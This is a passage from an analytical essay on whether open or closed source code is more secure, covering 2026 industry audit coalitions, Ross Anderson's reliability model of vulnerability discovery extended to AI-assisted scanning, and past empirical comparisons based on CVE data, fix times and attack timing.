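Companies can share the cost of auditing a library, but each is tempted to let another pay because every user benefits either way. Paying still makes sense for some very large companies, because a flaw in Linux could cost them more than the audit would. For the rest, the industry set up several coalitions in mid-2026. Infosecurity Magazine's comparison shows that the coalitions differ most in who gets the fixes.

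| Coalition | Led by | Contributions | Who gets the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | $5 billion and 20,000 of the companies' engineers | Customers, in coordination with the original project |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | Flaws that members have found with AI, over 40,000 by early July | Members first, then the original project |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Fees, plus one to ten engineers from each member | The original project, and through it everyone |
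| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's finance group | A shared fund, to which firms pay according to what they depend on | Members first in the pilot, with public copies where needed |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | Shared tools and techniques for securing software and AI agents | Not yet settled |

Athena deals with free-riding by giving its members early access to fixes. Chainguard patches flaws privately and gives members the repaired versions before the public learns of the flaws. This is a good reason to join, but it weakens the claim that everyone shares the benefit, because other users keep running the flawed versions in the meantime.

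Akrites comes closer to the open-source ideal. Its engineers check each report, remove duplicates and offer a patch to the project's maintainers. Duplicates made up about 30% of the thousands of reports it received in its first two months, so coordination alone saves a lot of work. But Akrites depends on its members continuing to pay for fixes that their competitors get free. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that after earlier flaws such as Heartbleed, everyone "got scared, got together and fixed things" and then moved on.

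Little-used projects are a harder problem because they have few users to share the cost, and donors direct their help toward important software. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service accepts established projects that matter for infrastructure and user security. Selection criteria include how many other projects depend on the code and whether attackers can reach it remotely, and new projects are usually turned away. The service is also meant for teams that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the projects that most need help.

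Many projects have no team. Robinson estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects have been abandoned or retired but are still in use. The Linux Foundation (2026) says that Akrites will be the "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages without an active maintainer. That leaves out abandoned projects that nobody considers critical, although attackers can scan them as easily as any others.

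The shared-audit argument is therefore strongest for libraries and operating systems that thousands of companies use. It is much weaker for a product like Cal.com's, which few other companies have a reason to audit.

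## The case that openness makes no difference in the long run

Both camps accept that flaws are easier to find in source code than in a binary, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from that. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that attackers and defenders gain equally under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, so publishing the code makes no difference in the long run. Some readers took him to mean that open systems are never safer than closed ones. The title of the expanded 2005 version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, limits the claim to ideal conditions.

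### Testing time and failures

Anderson started from a rule that engineers of safety-critical software have known for decades. For a large program to reach a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours, people have to test it for at least that long. Mean time to failure is the average time a program runs before a bug makes it fail.

Testers find the easy bugs first. After about ten minutes they might hit a bug with a mean time to failure of 10 minutes, and after half an hour, with some luck, one with a mean time of 42 minutes. After a million hours they have found most of the bugs that show up more often than once in a million hours, so the bugs that remain are mainly rarer ones.

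The same reasoning works for security if "failure" means that somebody finds a vulnerability, and a "test" is any attempt to find one, by a developer, a fuzzer or an attacker. After t hours of testing, with each bug fixed on discovery, the model gives:

failure rate ≈ K/t

K measures the initial quality of the code, and a lower K is better. It is the number of bugs that testers find each time total testing time grows by a factor of about 2.7. If K is 100, then after 1,000 hours of testing, testers find a bug every 10 hours on average. After 10,000 hours, they find one every 100 hours, and they have found about 230 more bugs in the meantime. For the next tenfold improvement, they need to test for another 90,000 hours and find about another 230 bugs.

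### Where the formula comes from

Brady, Anderson and Ball derived the formula in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), with methods borrowed from thermodynamics. Give each bug i its own rate Eᵢ, the chance that a single random test triggers it. The chance that the bug survives t tests is e^(−Eᵢt). If it survives, it makes the next test fail with probability Eᵢ. The program's failure rate is the sum of these contributions over all bugs:

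E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

Anderson's two papers on open and closed systems print this sum without the first Eᵢ, so it gives the number of bugs that remain, which falls much more slowly. The appendix to each paper includes the factor, so the slip doesn't affect the result.

After t tests, bugs with high failure rates are almost certainly gone, and bugs with very low rates remain but hardly ever cause a failure. Bugs in between, with rates of around 1/t, contribute the most to the program's failure rate. No bug can contribute more than 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.7, so a program that started with N bugs has a failure rate of at most N/(e·t). Bishop and Bloomfield proved this limit in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996).

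The failure rate could still fall far below an upper limit of this kind. If all bugs were equally hard to find, it would eventually fall exponentially, and testers would soon have a nearly clean program. It stays near K/t only if bugs vary widely in difficulty, with about as many taking between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as between 10,000 and 100,000. Then, however long testing has gone on, there are always more bugs that would take somewhat longer to find. Brady and colleagues found roughly this spread in old data on IBM's commercial software, at least among bugs that rarely caused failures. Bugs that caused failures more often were scarcer than the formula implies, which makes sense if earlier testing had already removed many of them.

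Later evidence is mixed. In *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012), Nguyen and Massacci checked the formula against 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. If the failure rate falls as K/t, the total number of known flaws should rise quickly at first and then more slowly, following a logarithmic curve. Only Internet Explorer 7 came close to that curve, and its result was inconclusive. In many releases the total rose in nearly a straight line. Nguyen and Massacci concluded that the model doesn't suit vulnerabilities.

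But they measured t in months since release, whereas in the model t is the amount of testing. If a browser attracts more researchers every month, its flaws can keep appearing at a steady rate even though each one takes more work to find. Their result is good evidence against using K/t to forecast flaws from the time since release, but weaker evidence against the theorem. The theorem is also hard to refute, because nobody records how much testing a program has had.

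The Linux kernel fits better. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measured how often developers had to fix kernel code of different ages from 2018 to 2025. The rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the code's age, and the rate at a given age hardly changed from year to year. Beale also used calendar time, but the pace of work on Linux was fairly steady. Some of the decline may instead come from developers rewriting or deleting old code, which removes its bugs.

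### Why the difficulty cancels out

Anderson uses λ (lambda) for how many times harder a flaw is to find without source code than with it. He cites Fenton and Neil's estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If λ is 5, the 10-minute bug takes 50 minutes to find and the 42-minute bug takes three and a half hours.

That looks like a clear advantage for closed software. If testers had the source code and attackers don't, the failure rate that attackers see is K/(λt), a fifth of what it would be for an open program. (The sum printed for this case slows the past testing down by λ as well, which would give a different answer, but the accompanying text describes the case correctly.)

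Now suppose the testers didn't have the source code either. Their work was also five times slower, so 10,000 hours of testing removed only the flaws that 2,000 hours with the source would have removed. Somebody with the source code would find the remaining flaws at a rate of K/2,000 an hour. An attacker without it is five times slower, and so finds them at a rate of K/10,000. An open program that has had 10,000 hours of testing has exactly the same failure rate. In symbols:

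(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The difficulty slows attackers down, but it slowed the testers down by the same factor, so λ disappears.

The two programs are equally hard to attack, but the closed one contains K × ln λ more flaws, where ln is the natural logarithm. With K at 100 and λ at 5, that is about 160 extra flaws. They do no extra harm as long as λ stays at 5, but if λ falls, attackers can find flaws that testers could not.

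### Assumptions and exceptions

Anderson compares his theorem to a famous result about auctions. Under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money on average. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Real bidders panic, signal to each other and scare off rivals. The auction theorem is useful because designers can use it to see which conditions to worry about, and Anderson wanted his own theorem to serve the same purpose for open and closed systems.

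The argument that openness makes no difference in the long run assumes that a program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. For the benefits of openness to attackers and defenders to cancel out, attackers must also have as much difficulty finding flaws as past testers did.

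Small departures from these assumptions may not matter. If only 85% of fixes work, for example, Brady and colleagues get much the same curve. Departures from random testing are more serious. Testers concentrate on the parts of a program they know, and a program that seems reliable to one tester often shows several important bugs soon after a second tester starts. An AI model presumably has its own biases, so a thousand scans with one model may find far fewer bugs than a thousand hours of varied testing.

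Anderson lists many ways in which real systems break the symmetry, and several of them change K or t. Programmers may take more care over code that others will read, as Hoepman and Jacobs also argued, and skilled programmers may prefer to work on open projects. Both would give open software a lower K, and that advantage doesn't fade with testing, because at any given t a program with half the K has half the failure rate.

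How much useful testing a program gets depends on who tests it. Linux users may be better at reporting problems than Windows users, who tend to reboot and carry on. Hostile testers find more than friendly ones. For example, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany lost legal access to it and put considerable effort into breaking the encryption.

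Anderson tried to estimate the net effect by comparing Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that so much more testing should have made Windows far more reliable, and inferred that Linux made up the gap through better code or more effective testing. This isn't strong evidence, because most users never test for vulnerabilities, as the seventeen-year-old FreeBSD flaw showed.

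Vendors' incentives undermine the assumption that they fix bugs immediately. A company racing to dominate a market ships its product once it is good enough, and may leave in serious bugs that are found late. Some vendors keep quiet about flaws because a patch would contradict earlier promises of perfect security. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

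Anderson uses "transaction costs" to mean mainly the cost of making the fixes. If a vendor gives outside testers its source code, they find flaws faster, and the program looks worse until the vendor has dealt with them. The failure rate then returns to where it would have been anyway, but the vendor's staff have had to fix many more flaws to get there. He considers this a good reason to stay closed in some cases. It is also a more careful version of Cal.com's argument that a small team can't keep up. In his model, though, the extra flaws remain in the closed code, so a company that closes its code is putting off the work for as long as λ stays high.

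Flaws are often related, too. Banks had used specialized processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years, and few outsiders had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly followed and made the technology largely useless. Related flaws can also help defenders, since one new tool or compiler feature may stop a whole class of attack. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe a study of FreeBSD by Andy Ozment, who found that different people were likely to rediscover the same flaws. That is evidence against independence, which Eric Rescorla also assumes when he argues that fixing flaws barely reduces their supply.

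Anderson also puts numbers on an old complaint, that attackers have the advantage, and his argument applies whether the code is open or closed. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each so obscure that it takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among those fixed is roughly one in a thousand. To have a better than even chance of fixing it, the defender would need most of a billion hours.

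The exception most relevant to AI is what Anderson calls transients. K/t describes a program in equilibrium, and a new method of attack disturbs that equilibrium. When someone publishes such a method, it may be easy to tell from the source code whether it applies to Linux, but much more work to find out for Windows.

AI has disturbed the equilibrium in open code as well. Beale found that by the third quarter of 2026, developers were fixing Linux code more than six months old at about three times the normal rate for its age, after allowing for better record-keeping. The old code hadn't got worse, so people were evidently finding more of the flaws already in it. The increase was largest for the oldest code. Without the allowance for record-keeping, the rate in the six months to September was around 2.5 to 3 times normal for ordinary code one to four years old, and 4 to 6 times normal for code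 five to ten years old. AI therefore seems to help most with the flaws that were hardest to find, an effect that a single multiplier can't represent.

### If AI makes closed code easier to search

Anderson didn't consider what happens when λ changes after years of testing, so the calculations from here on extend his model.

Suppose a company sold a closed program for many years while outsiders tested it at a difficulty of λ_old. Then AI tools get better at analyzing binaries, and attackers face a lower difficulty, λ_new. The past testing was worth t/λ_old hours with the source code, and attackers now work at 1/λ_new of the speed they would have with it. The failure rate becomes:

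(λ_old/λ_new) × K/t

If λ was 4, the middle of Fenton and Neil's range, and is now 1.2, the closed program is about 3.3 times as exposed as before. The 1.2 is an assumed value, chosen to illustrate AI that handles binaries almost as well as source code. An open program does not become more exposed in this way, because its testers always had the source code.

The factor of 3.3 includes only the change in λ. If AI also makes searching source code three times as fast, an open program becomes three times as exposed as before, and the closed one becomes ten times as exposed.

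The penalty shrinks as people test the program with the new tools. To get back to its old failure rate at the same search speed, the closed program in this example needs further testing equal to 70% of all its testing to date. With K at 100, that means finding and fixing about 120 more flaws. If both programs double their original amount of testing, the closed one is still about 1.5 times as exposed as the open one, and the gap keeps narrowing after that. The theorem's "long run" therefore does arrive eventually. AI could bring it sooner, since agents can do years' worth of testing in weeks, but only if the people who find the flaws report them, rather than keeping them for attacks, and the vendor fixes them.

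This case is bad news for companies that ship binaries, but it applies much less to hosted services.

### If the vendor scans its own code

In the opposite case, a vendor uses AI to search its own source code while outsiders still have to work without the source. If all the useful testing happens inside the company, attackers find failures at a rate of K/(λt). With λ at 4, the closed program is a quarter as exposed as an open one with the same amount of testing.

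Anderson knew about this case but thought it would hardly matter. A company might have dozens of staff testing a product for months, and then tens of thousands of outside users trying it before the full release. Even if λ were as high as 100, he wrote, the early testing would be "quickly swamped" by the outsiders' much greater effort.

To see when that holds, suppose insiders have tested for a hours with the source code and outsiders for b hours without it. The failure rate for attackers is then:

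K/(λa + b)

An hour of inside testing is worth λ hours of outside testing. Suppose 30 insiders and 30,000 outsiders all work the same number of hours. If λ is 100, the insiders' work is worth that of 3,000 outsiders, or about 9% of the total. If λ is 4, their share is less than half a percent, so the outsiders contribute far more in both cases.

That conclusion depends on inside testing being scarce, as it is when the company has to pay every tester a salary. If the company's AI agents can do as much testing as 30,000 people, and λ is 4, inside testing makes up 80% of the total. Attackers then find flaws at 40% of the rate they would if the company published the code and everyone did the same amount of testing. Microsoft's scans of Windows are an example of inside testing by AI. Even in 2005, outsiders probably contributed less than their numbers suggested, since most were ordinary users.

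Early evidence shows that inside testing has grown quickly but has not replaced outside testing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 organizations with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The average organization published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before it had access, and about 32 a month afterwards. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled over the same period, and the organizations' own finds made up only about a third of the total increase. The true share may be a little higher, because vendors don't always say who found a flaw.

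Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of these organizations' published flaws, but about the same number. The attacks therefore did not clearly show the lower failure rate that the formula predicts. The group also includes the Linux Foundation, and several of the companies publish some of their code, so this isn't a clean test of closed software.

### What openness has to bring in

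By the same formula, an open program has a lower failure rate than a closed one only if openness brings better code or additional testing. When the code is public, outsiders work as efficiently as insiders, but so do attackers, and the failure rate is K/(a + b). With equal testing and equally good code, this is never lower than the closed program's K/(λa + b). If the code is equally good, the additional testing has to exceed (λ − 1) × a, which at a λ of 4 is three more hours by outsiders for every hour by insiders.

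A widely used library whose owner does little testing can easily meet that condition. A small company's product may not, particularly if the company scans its own code heavily. But the requirement drops steeply as λ falls. When λ is 1.2, one additional hour by outsiders for every five by insiders is enough. So as AI makes it easier to work without source code, an open project needs less outside help to justify publishing.

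The theorem therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and its author didn't think it did. Anderson and Moore later wrote that the question of open security "may be an empirical one". The answer depends on how large λ is, how much testing publication attracts, how good the code is, and how quickly developers fix the bugs people find.

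## What past comparisons of open and closed software found

Researchers have compared the security records of open and closed programs since the mid-2000s. Anderson's theorem predicts that the two should be about equal, and most of the comparisons found small differences or none. This is weak support for the theorem because comparisons based on the available records could easily miss a large difference or find one that doesn't exist.

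### Seventeen programs

Schryen made the broadest of the older comparisons. He picked 17 widely used programs, nine closed and eight open, and grouped them by purpose so that he could compare a browser with a browser. He took their CVE entries up to January 2009 from the National Vulnerability Database, an American government database that adds severity scores to the CVE list. He then searched vendors' websites and other sources by hand for patches. The programs that pair off most neatly are these:

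| Program | Source | Published flaws | Highly severe | No patch found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 74 | 46% | 49 (66%) |
| Firefox 2 | Open | 167 | 37% | 34 (20%) |
| Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 23 | 39% | 15 (65%) |
| Thunderbird 1 | Open | 110 | 47% | 6 (5%) |
| IIS 5 (web server) | Closed | 83 | 36% | 40 (48%) |
| Apache 2 (web server) | Open | 80 | 19% | 21 (26%) |
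| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 99 | 68% | 4 (4%) |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 19 | 63% | 4 (21%) |

The totals didn't consistently favor open or closed software. Firefox had more than twice as many published flaws as Internet Explorer, although Internet Explorer had more unpatched flaws. The two web servers had almost the same number of published flaws, and Microsoft Office had five times as many as OpenOffice, though Office had also been out for two years longer.

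Severity scores run from 0 to 10. Schryen took the median score for each program, and then the median of those medians, which was 6.8 for closed programs and 5.7 for open ones. His test gave a p-value of 0.11, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time if openness made no difference. Researchers usually want less than 5%. Highly severe flaws made up 46% of the flaws in the median closed program and 30% in the median open one, a difference with a p-value of 0.06.

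Schryen concluded that open and closed source programs do not differ significantly. But with only 17 programs, a difference would have to be very large to be statistically significant. His results are compatible with no difference or with a moderate advantage for open source.

The gap in patching looks wider, with 30.4% of published flaws unpatched in the median closed program and 17.6% in the median open one. Schryen attributes it to each vendor's policy, and his figures support this. Six of the nine closed programs came from Microsoft, and the closed median is the figure for Windows 2000. Microsoft left 4% of the flaws in Office unpatched, about 30% in each version of Windows and two thirds in Internet Explorer. All of these are closed, so closed source can't explain the differences between them. Microsoft seems to have chosen what to fix by severity, since the median severity score in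 Internet Explorer was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones. Apple left only 7% of the flaws in Mac OS X unpatched and Oracle left 13% in its database, both lower than the share in the median open program.

Schryen concedes that open development seems to prevent the worst patching. Apache had the highest share of unpatched flaws among the eight open programs, at 26%, but that was far below Internet Explorer's share. However, he counted a flaw as unpatched whenever he could find no record of a patch, so a vendor that fixed flaws without announcing it would look worse than it was.

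### What a CVE count measures

Schryen himself warned against ranking the programs by their number of flaws, because he had no good figures for their size or for how much interest researchers took in them. Steve Christey, who worked on CVE at MITRE, and Brian Martin, who worked on a rival database, were blunter. They wrote in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that they were sick of sloppy research based on their data.

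They point out that a flaw gets an entry only if somebody chooses to examine that program, has the skill to find the flaw, and decides to report it. The people who run the database then have to notice the report and accept it. One database may also list ten related flaws under a single number while another numbers each separately.

Individual researchers can therefore greatly change the totals. In August 2008, one person with a crude but effective method for finding a single type of flaw caused a spike in the worldwide figures for that type. Another researcher had published many flaws in industrial control systems, but stopped because his new business could profit from keeping them private. A decision like that would lower the count of such flaws even if the software had not improved.

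A count of CVE entries is roughly a product of four quantities:

CVE entries = flaws in the code × share found × share published × entries per flaw

Comparing the quality of two programs requires the number of flaws in each or, better, the vulnerability density, which is the number of flaws per thousand lines of code. The CVE list gives only the number of flaws reported, which depends on both how many exist and what share of them people find and report.

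Suppose programs A and B each have a million lines of code, with 1,000 flaws in A and 200 in B. Few researchers examine A, and they find 5% of its flaws. Many examine B, and they find half. A's owner publishes 60% of the flaws they find and fixes the rest quietly, while B's developers publish every flaw found. Each published flaw gets one entry.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 1,000 | 200 |
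| Flaws per thousand lines | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Found and fixed | 50 | 100 |
| CVE entries | 30 | 100 |
| Flaws left | 950 | 100 |

B started with a fifth as many flaws as A and now has about a tenth as many left, but it has more than three times as many entries in the CVE list. Comparing CVE counts would therefore wrongly suggest that B is buggier.

The gaps in real data can be as large as those in the example. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They found 136 OpenBSD flaws that had no CVE number, and 175 CVE numbers that each covered several Firefox flaws. Counting CVE entries would therefore have undercounted the flaws in both programs.

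After cleaning their data, Shi and colleagues found that Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line as OpenBSD. Both programs are open source, so openness doesn't explain the difference. OpenBSD's developers are unusually strict about security, which may account for much of it. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Firefox has far more users and so probably attracts more people looking for flaws. Cleaning the data can correct the number of entries per flaw, but it can't adjust for search effort, because nobody recorded the hours spent searching.

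Vendors also differ in how much they disclose. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (Christey, 2006) compared flaws that open and closed operating-system vendors had announced, with at least 1,700 in each group. Christey published only the mix of flaw types and withheld the totals because he thought readers would misuse them to compare security. Even the mix was hard to interpret, because in the 2006 data 45% of the closed vendors' flaws came with too little detail for him to classify, compared with about 10% of the open vendors' flaws.

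One of Christey's findings suggests that how people look for flaws determines which ones they find. Format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for formatting output, appeared more often in open systems, and none had been announced in closed systems outside the Unix family since 2003. Christey suspected that this had little to do with the quality of the code. A researcher with the source can find the risky function calls with a simple text search, whereas few people at the time were reverse-engineering binaries. The closed systems may have had just as many of these flaws without anyone noticing.

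People have still used CVE counts to rank products. According to Tripwire's *No, CVE Details Did Not Just Prove Android Security Stinks*, headlines based on these counts said the most vulnerable product was Internet Explorer in 2014, Apple's OS X in 2015 and Android in 2016.

### How quickly vendors fix flaws

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring how long fixes take. If a vendor takes 30 days to fix each flaw, the average is 30 days whether people report ten flaws or a thousand.

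Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, compared how long open-source developers and proprietary vendors took to fix operating-system flaws from the early 2000s. For the roughly 450 flaws with known dates, open-source developers took 33.8 days on average and proprietary vendors took 42.4. For another 170 flaws, the researchers couldn't establish when the vendor had first heard of the problem. When they filled those gaps with random values that resembled the known cases, the averages moved closer together, to 34.3 and 38.9 days. Only the original difference was statistically significant. Fix times also varied enormously within each group, so the modest difference in averages is of little use for predicting how long a particular flaw will take to fix.

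They also found that people reported new flaws at nearly the same rate, one every 4.6 days in open systems and one every 4.8 days in proprietary ones. Yet open systems had at most 3% of the desktop market in those years. This could be because Linux was a worse product that a small number of users happened to test very well, or because researchers preferred systems whose code they could read, and the figures fit both explanations.

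Google's Project Zero team looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products. Its dates are more reliable because it sends the reports itself. Schoen (2022) published its figures for 2019 to 2021. Linux developers took an average of 32 days to fix a reported bug in 2019 and 15 days in 2021. Microsoft's average fell from 85 days to 76, and Apple's from 71 to 64. Over the whole period, PortSwigger gives averages of 25 days for Linux, 46 for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 83 for Microsoft.

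These are the best recent figures in favor of open source, and the gap is much wider than the one Sridhar and colleagues found. However, the Linux average comes from only 25 bugs, according to MyBroadband's *Linux developers faster at fixing security bugs than Microsoft and Apple*. Project Zero cautioned that its samples were small and that its researchers choose their own targets, according to Desde Linux's *Linux vulnerabilities are the fastest to fix*. A Linux fix may also take longer to reach people, as happened with Copy Fail.

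The browser figures support Schryen's view that the vendor matters more than the license. PortSwigger reports that an update reached users 30 days after the bug report for Chrome, 38 days for Firefox and 73 days for Safari. All three browsers use open-source engines. Apple took about as long with Safari as with its products in general.

### How soon attacks begin

Sam Ransbotham, a professor at Boston College, studied attackers' behavior in a paper he presented in 2010. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he used about 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. These systems watch network traffic and raise an alert when something matches a signature, a pattern typical of a known attack. Ransbotham linked two years of these alerts to entries in the National Vulnerability Database and classified each affected product as open or closed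 source.

Attacks on open-source flaws started about three days sooner than attacks on closed-source flaws and eventually spread about 50% more widely. Attackers were also more likely to try to exploit an open-source flaw, probably because source code shows them exactly where a known flaw is and how to reach it. Ransbotham found that attackers moved faster once a signature was available, which suggests that they learn from defensive tools too.

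Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected on the day of the presentation. His main point, in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (Aitel, 2010), concerns how vendors release fixes. Microsoft issues them in batches. If one batch fixes ten flaws, an attacker targeting computers without the update needs an exploit for only one, so the other nine go into the data as closed-source flaws that nobody attacked. An open-source project that fixes the same ten flaws one at a time gives attackers a reason to exploit each of them. Aitel also thought a single popular bug in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the whole result. The data leave out zero-days, which have no signature yet.

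Batching could well explain why attackers used a larger share of the open-source flaws. It is a less obvious explanation for the three-day head start, and Aitel didn't reanalyze the data to show that the result would change. The head start is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed estimate of how much source code helped attackers exploit publicly disclosed flaws in the late 2000s.

Ransbotham's study can't show which kind of software is safer overall, because its data begin with already published flaws and so leave out any that early readers removed. A later version, *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, suggests that openness may help before release, when readers can catch flaws early, and hurt afterwards, when attackers can study the ones that remain. Xakep (2010) reports that this was part of why Ransbotham declined to call open source less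 secure.

### How long OpenBSD's original flaws lasted

If testing makes programs safer, people should find fewer flaws in old code over time. Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems. He found none in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and a doubtful one in a version of Linux. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked again, with better data on a system whose developers cared a great deal about security.

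"Milk or Wine" tracked OpenBSD from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through fourteen later versions until November 2005. For each reported flaw, it used the project's public change history to find when the flaw entered the code. Rescorla had relied on a database that often left out older versions that had the same flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. This kind of study is much easier for open source, because outsiders can rarely see the history of closed code.

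Of the 140 flaws in their data, 87 (62%) were already there in version 2.3. At least 61% of the code in the last version they examined had not changed since 1998, so the old code did not have unusually many flaws for its size.

Half of the original flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find. The true median must be longer, since people had not found them all. They reported 58 original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only a logarithmic one fit. In that model, the reporting rate eventually falls in much the same way as Anderson's K/t. By its estimate, the rate fell from one new report every 20 days at the beginning of the study to one every 42 days at the end. The model also implied that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws, leaving some 40 in the code.

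The decline suggests that scrutiny of public code works, but slowly, even for a project that takes security very seriously. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that AI found in 2026 was in the system for most of the study period, but it isn't among the 140 flaws the study counted because no one had reported it.

Shi and colleagues extended the work to 2020 and again found that OpenBSD's vulnerability density fell as the system aged. New code was no cleaner than old code had been, so most of the improvement came from finding and fixing flaws rather than from better programming. Schryen, by contrast, found that the number of known flaws rose at a steady rate in 12 of the 17 programs he studied, including both open and closed ones, over the few years he covered.

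Ozment and Schechter admit that they couldn't measure effort either, so fewer reports might mean that flaws had become harder to find or that fewer people were looking. Their data suggest that attention matters a lot. Code new in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code, and that release added two pieces of security software that probably drew extra researchers. The study also didn't include a closed system, so it can't show whether openness caused the decline.

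*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the time between a program's release and its first four published flaws, for both open and closed software. It found that circumstances outside the program affected how quickly flaws appeared much more than the program's own qualities did.

### Running one tool over both kinds of code

A fairer comparison would require searching open and closed code equally hard. The closest older comparison used Coverity, a static analysis tool that its maker sold to companies and offered free to open-source projects as Coverity Scan. Because the same tool checked both kinds of code, differences in researchers' interest didn't affect the results.

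Open Source Guide's *Open source code quality on the rise* gives Coverity's 2012 figures as 0.69 defects per thousand lines for open source code and 0.68 for proprietary code, and its 2013 figures as 0.59 and 0.72. The gap was similar in 2014, at 0.61 and 0.76, according to the *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) from Synopsys, which had bought Coverity by then. The 2014 sample covered 2,650 open source projects and 8,776 commercial ones, with more than nine billion lines of code in total.

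But most defects are not vulnerabilities, and in the same report closed software did better on security. Synopsys also counted ten types of flaw that OWASP, a community of web security specialists, considers the most critical. Among Java projects that had any such flaws, it found 8.61 per 100,000 lines in open source and 0.56 in commercial code, a fifteenfold difference. Synopsys suggests that commercial developers deal with these flaws first because industry standards require it, in which case a low overall defect rate is a poor guide to security.

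The projects were not a random sample either. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) based its open-source figure on projects that use the Scan service. Developers who sign up for a bug-finding service probably care more about bugs than most developers do. They also fix what the tool reports, nearly 152,000 defects in 2014 alone, so a good score partly reflects their use of Coverity.

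The tool could also find only the kinds of mistakes it was built to detect. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects*, Coverity called it a difficult case and had to update its tool before OpenSSL's developers could use it to look for similar bugs. Tim Hudson, a co-founder of OpenSSL, told Synopsys that reviewing a large code base doesn't attract much interest from the "infinite internet eyeballs". After Heartbleed, the project got new funding, four full-time developers and many more volunteers. A team like that should find more flaws, which would raise OpenSSL's CVE count while making the software safer.

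### Why counts from 2026 are even harder to compare

Reports of vulnerabilities in open-source packages were rising steeply before the latest AI tools arrived. Akhavani (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, found that they had grown by 98% a year, while the number of packages grew by 25%. Part of this growth came from deliberately malicious packages rather than programmers' mistakes. Such packages accounted for 49% of the reports in NPM, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

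Akhavani also found that the average lifespan of a vulnerability had risen by 85%, and took this as a possible sign of declining security. It could equally be a sign of better searching, because finding flaws that have been in the code for ten years raises the average age of the flaws found, even as the code gets safer. AI tools should strengthen this effect, since they seem particularly good at finding old flaws, judging by Beale's figures for Linux.

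AI also changes the share of flaws that people find, by very different amounts in different programs. Suppose someone runs an AI scan on program B but not on program A. The scan finds half of B's 100 remaining flaws, and the developers fix and publish all 50. B now looks less secure by CVE count, with 150 entries to A's 30, even though it has only 50 flaws left to A's 950.

The number of bugs found in a real project also depends on how thoroughly people search it. Once Mosk's 13 organizations had Mythos Preview, they published about eight times as many bugs per month that they had found themselves, and their code can't have become eight times worse. AI companies choose which open-source projects to scan, usually the important ones. In OpenAI's program, Patch the Planet, the security company Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models to search open-source code. Users of the forum Hacker News discussed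 the program's work on dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses. One had removed dnsmasq from all his machines because so many security holes had come to light in 2025 and 2026. Another took the discovery of a single bug in OpenBSD as proof that its developers are careful. OpenBSD may well deserve the praise, but neither count is meaningful without knowing how thorough the search was.

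The direction of the error also depends on who runs the scan. When an outside company scans an open project, the fixes are public and the flaws often get CVE numbers. A company that scans its own closed code can decide how much to disclose, and if it catches a flaw before release, there is usually nothing to disclose. So open source could appear to be getting worse even if AI helped both kinds of software equally. A closed vendor that publishes most of what it finds can make its own software look worse instead, so Microsoft's patch totals for 2026 are no better a measure of how buggy Windows is.

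Hosted services are mostly missing from this record. Christey explained in 2006 that CVE covered only software that people distribute and left out custom code on particular websites. Schryen studied only programs that people install, and Sridhar and colleagues studied operating systems, which people also install. The older comparisons therefore have little bearing on the strongest case for secrecy, which is the case for keeping the code of a hosted service like Cal.com's closed.

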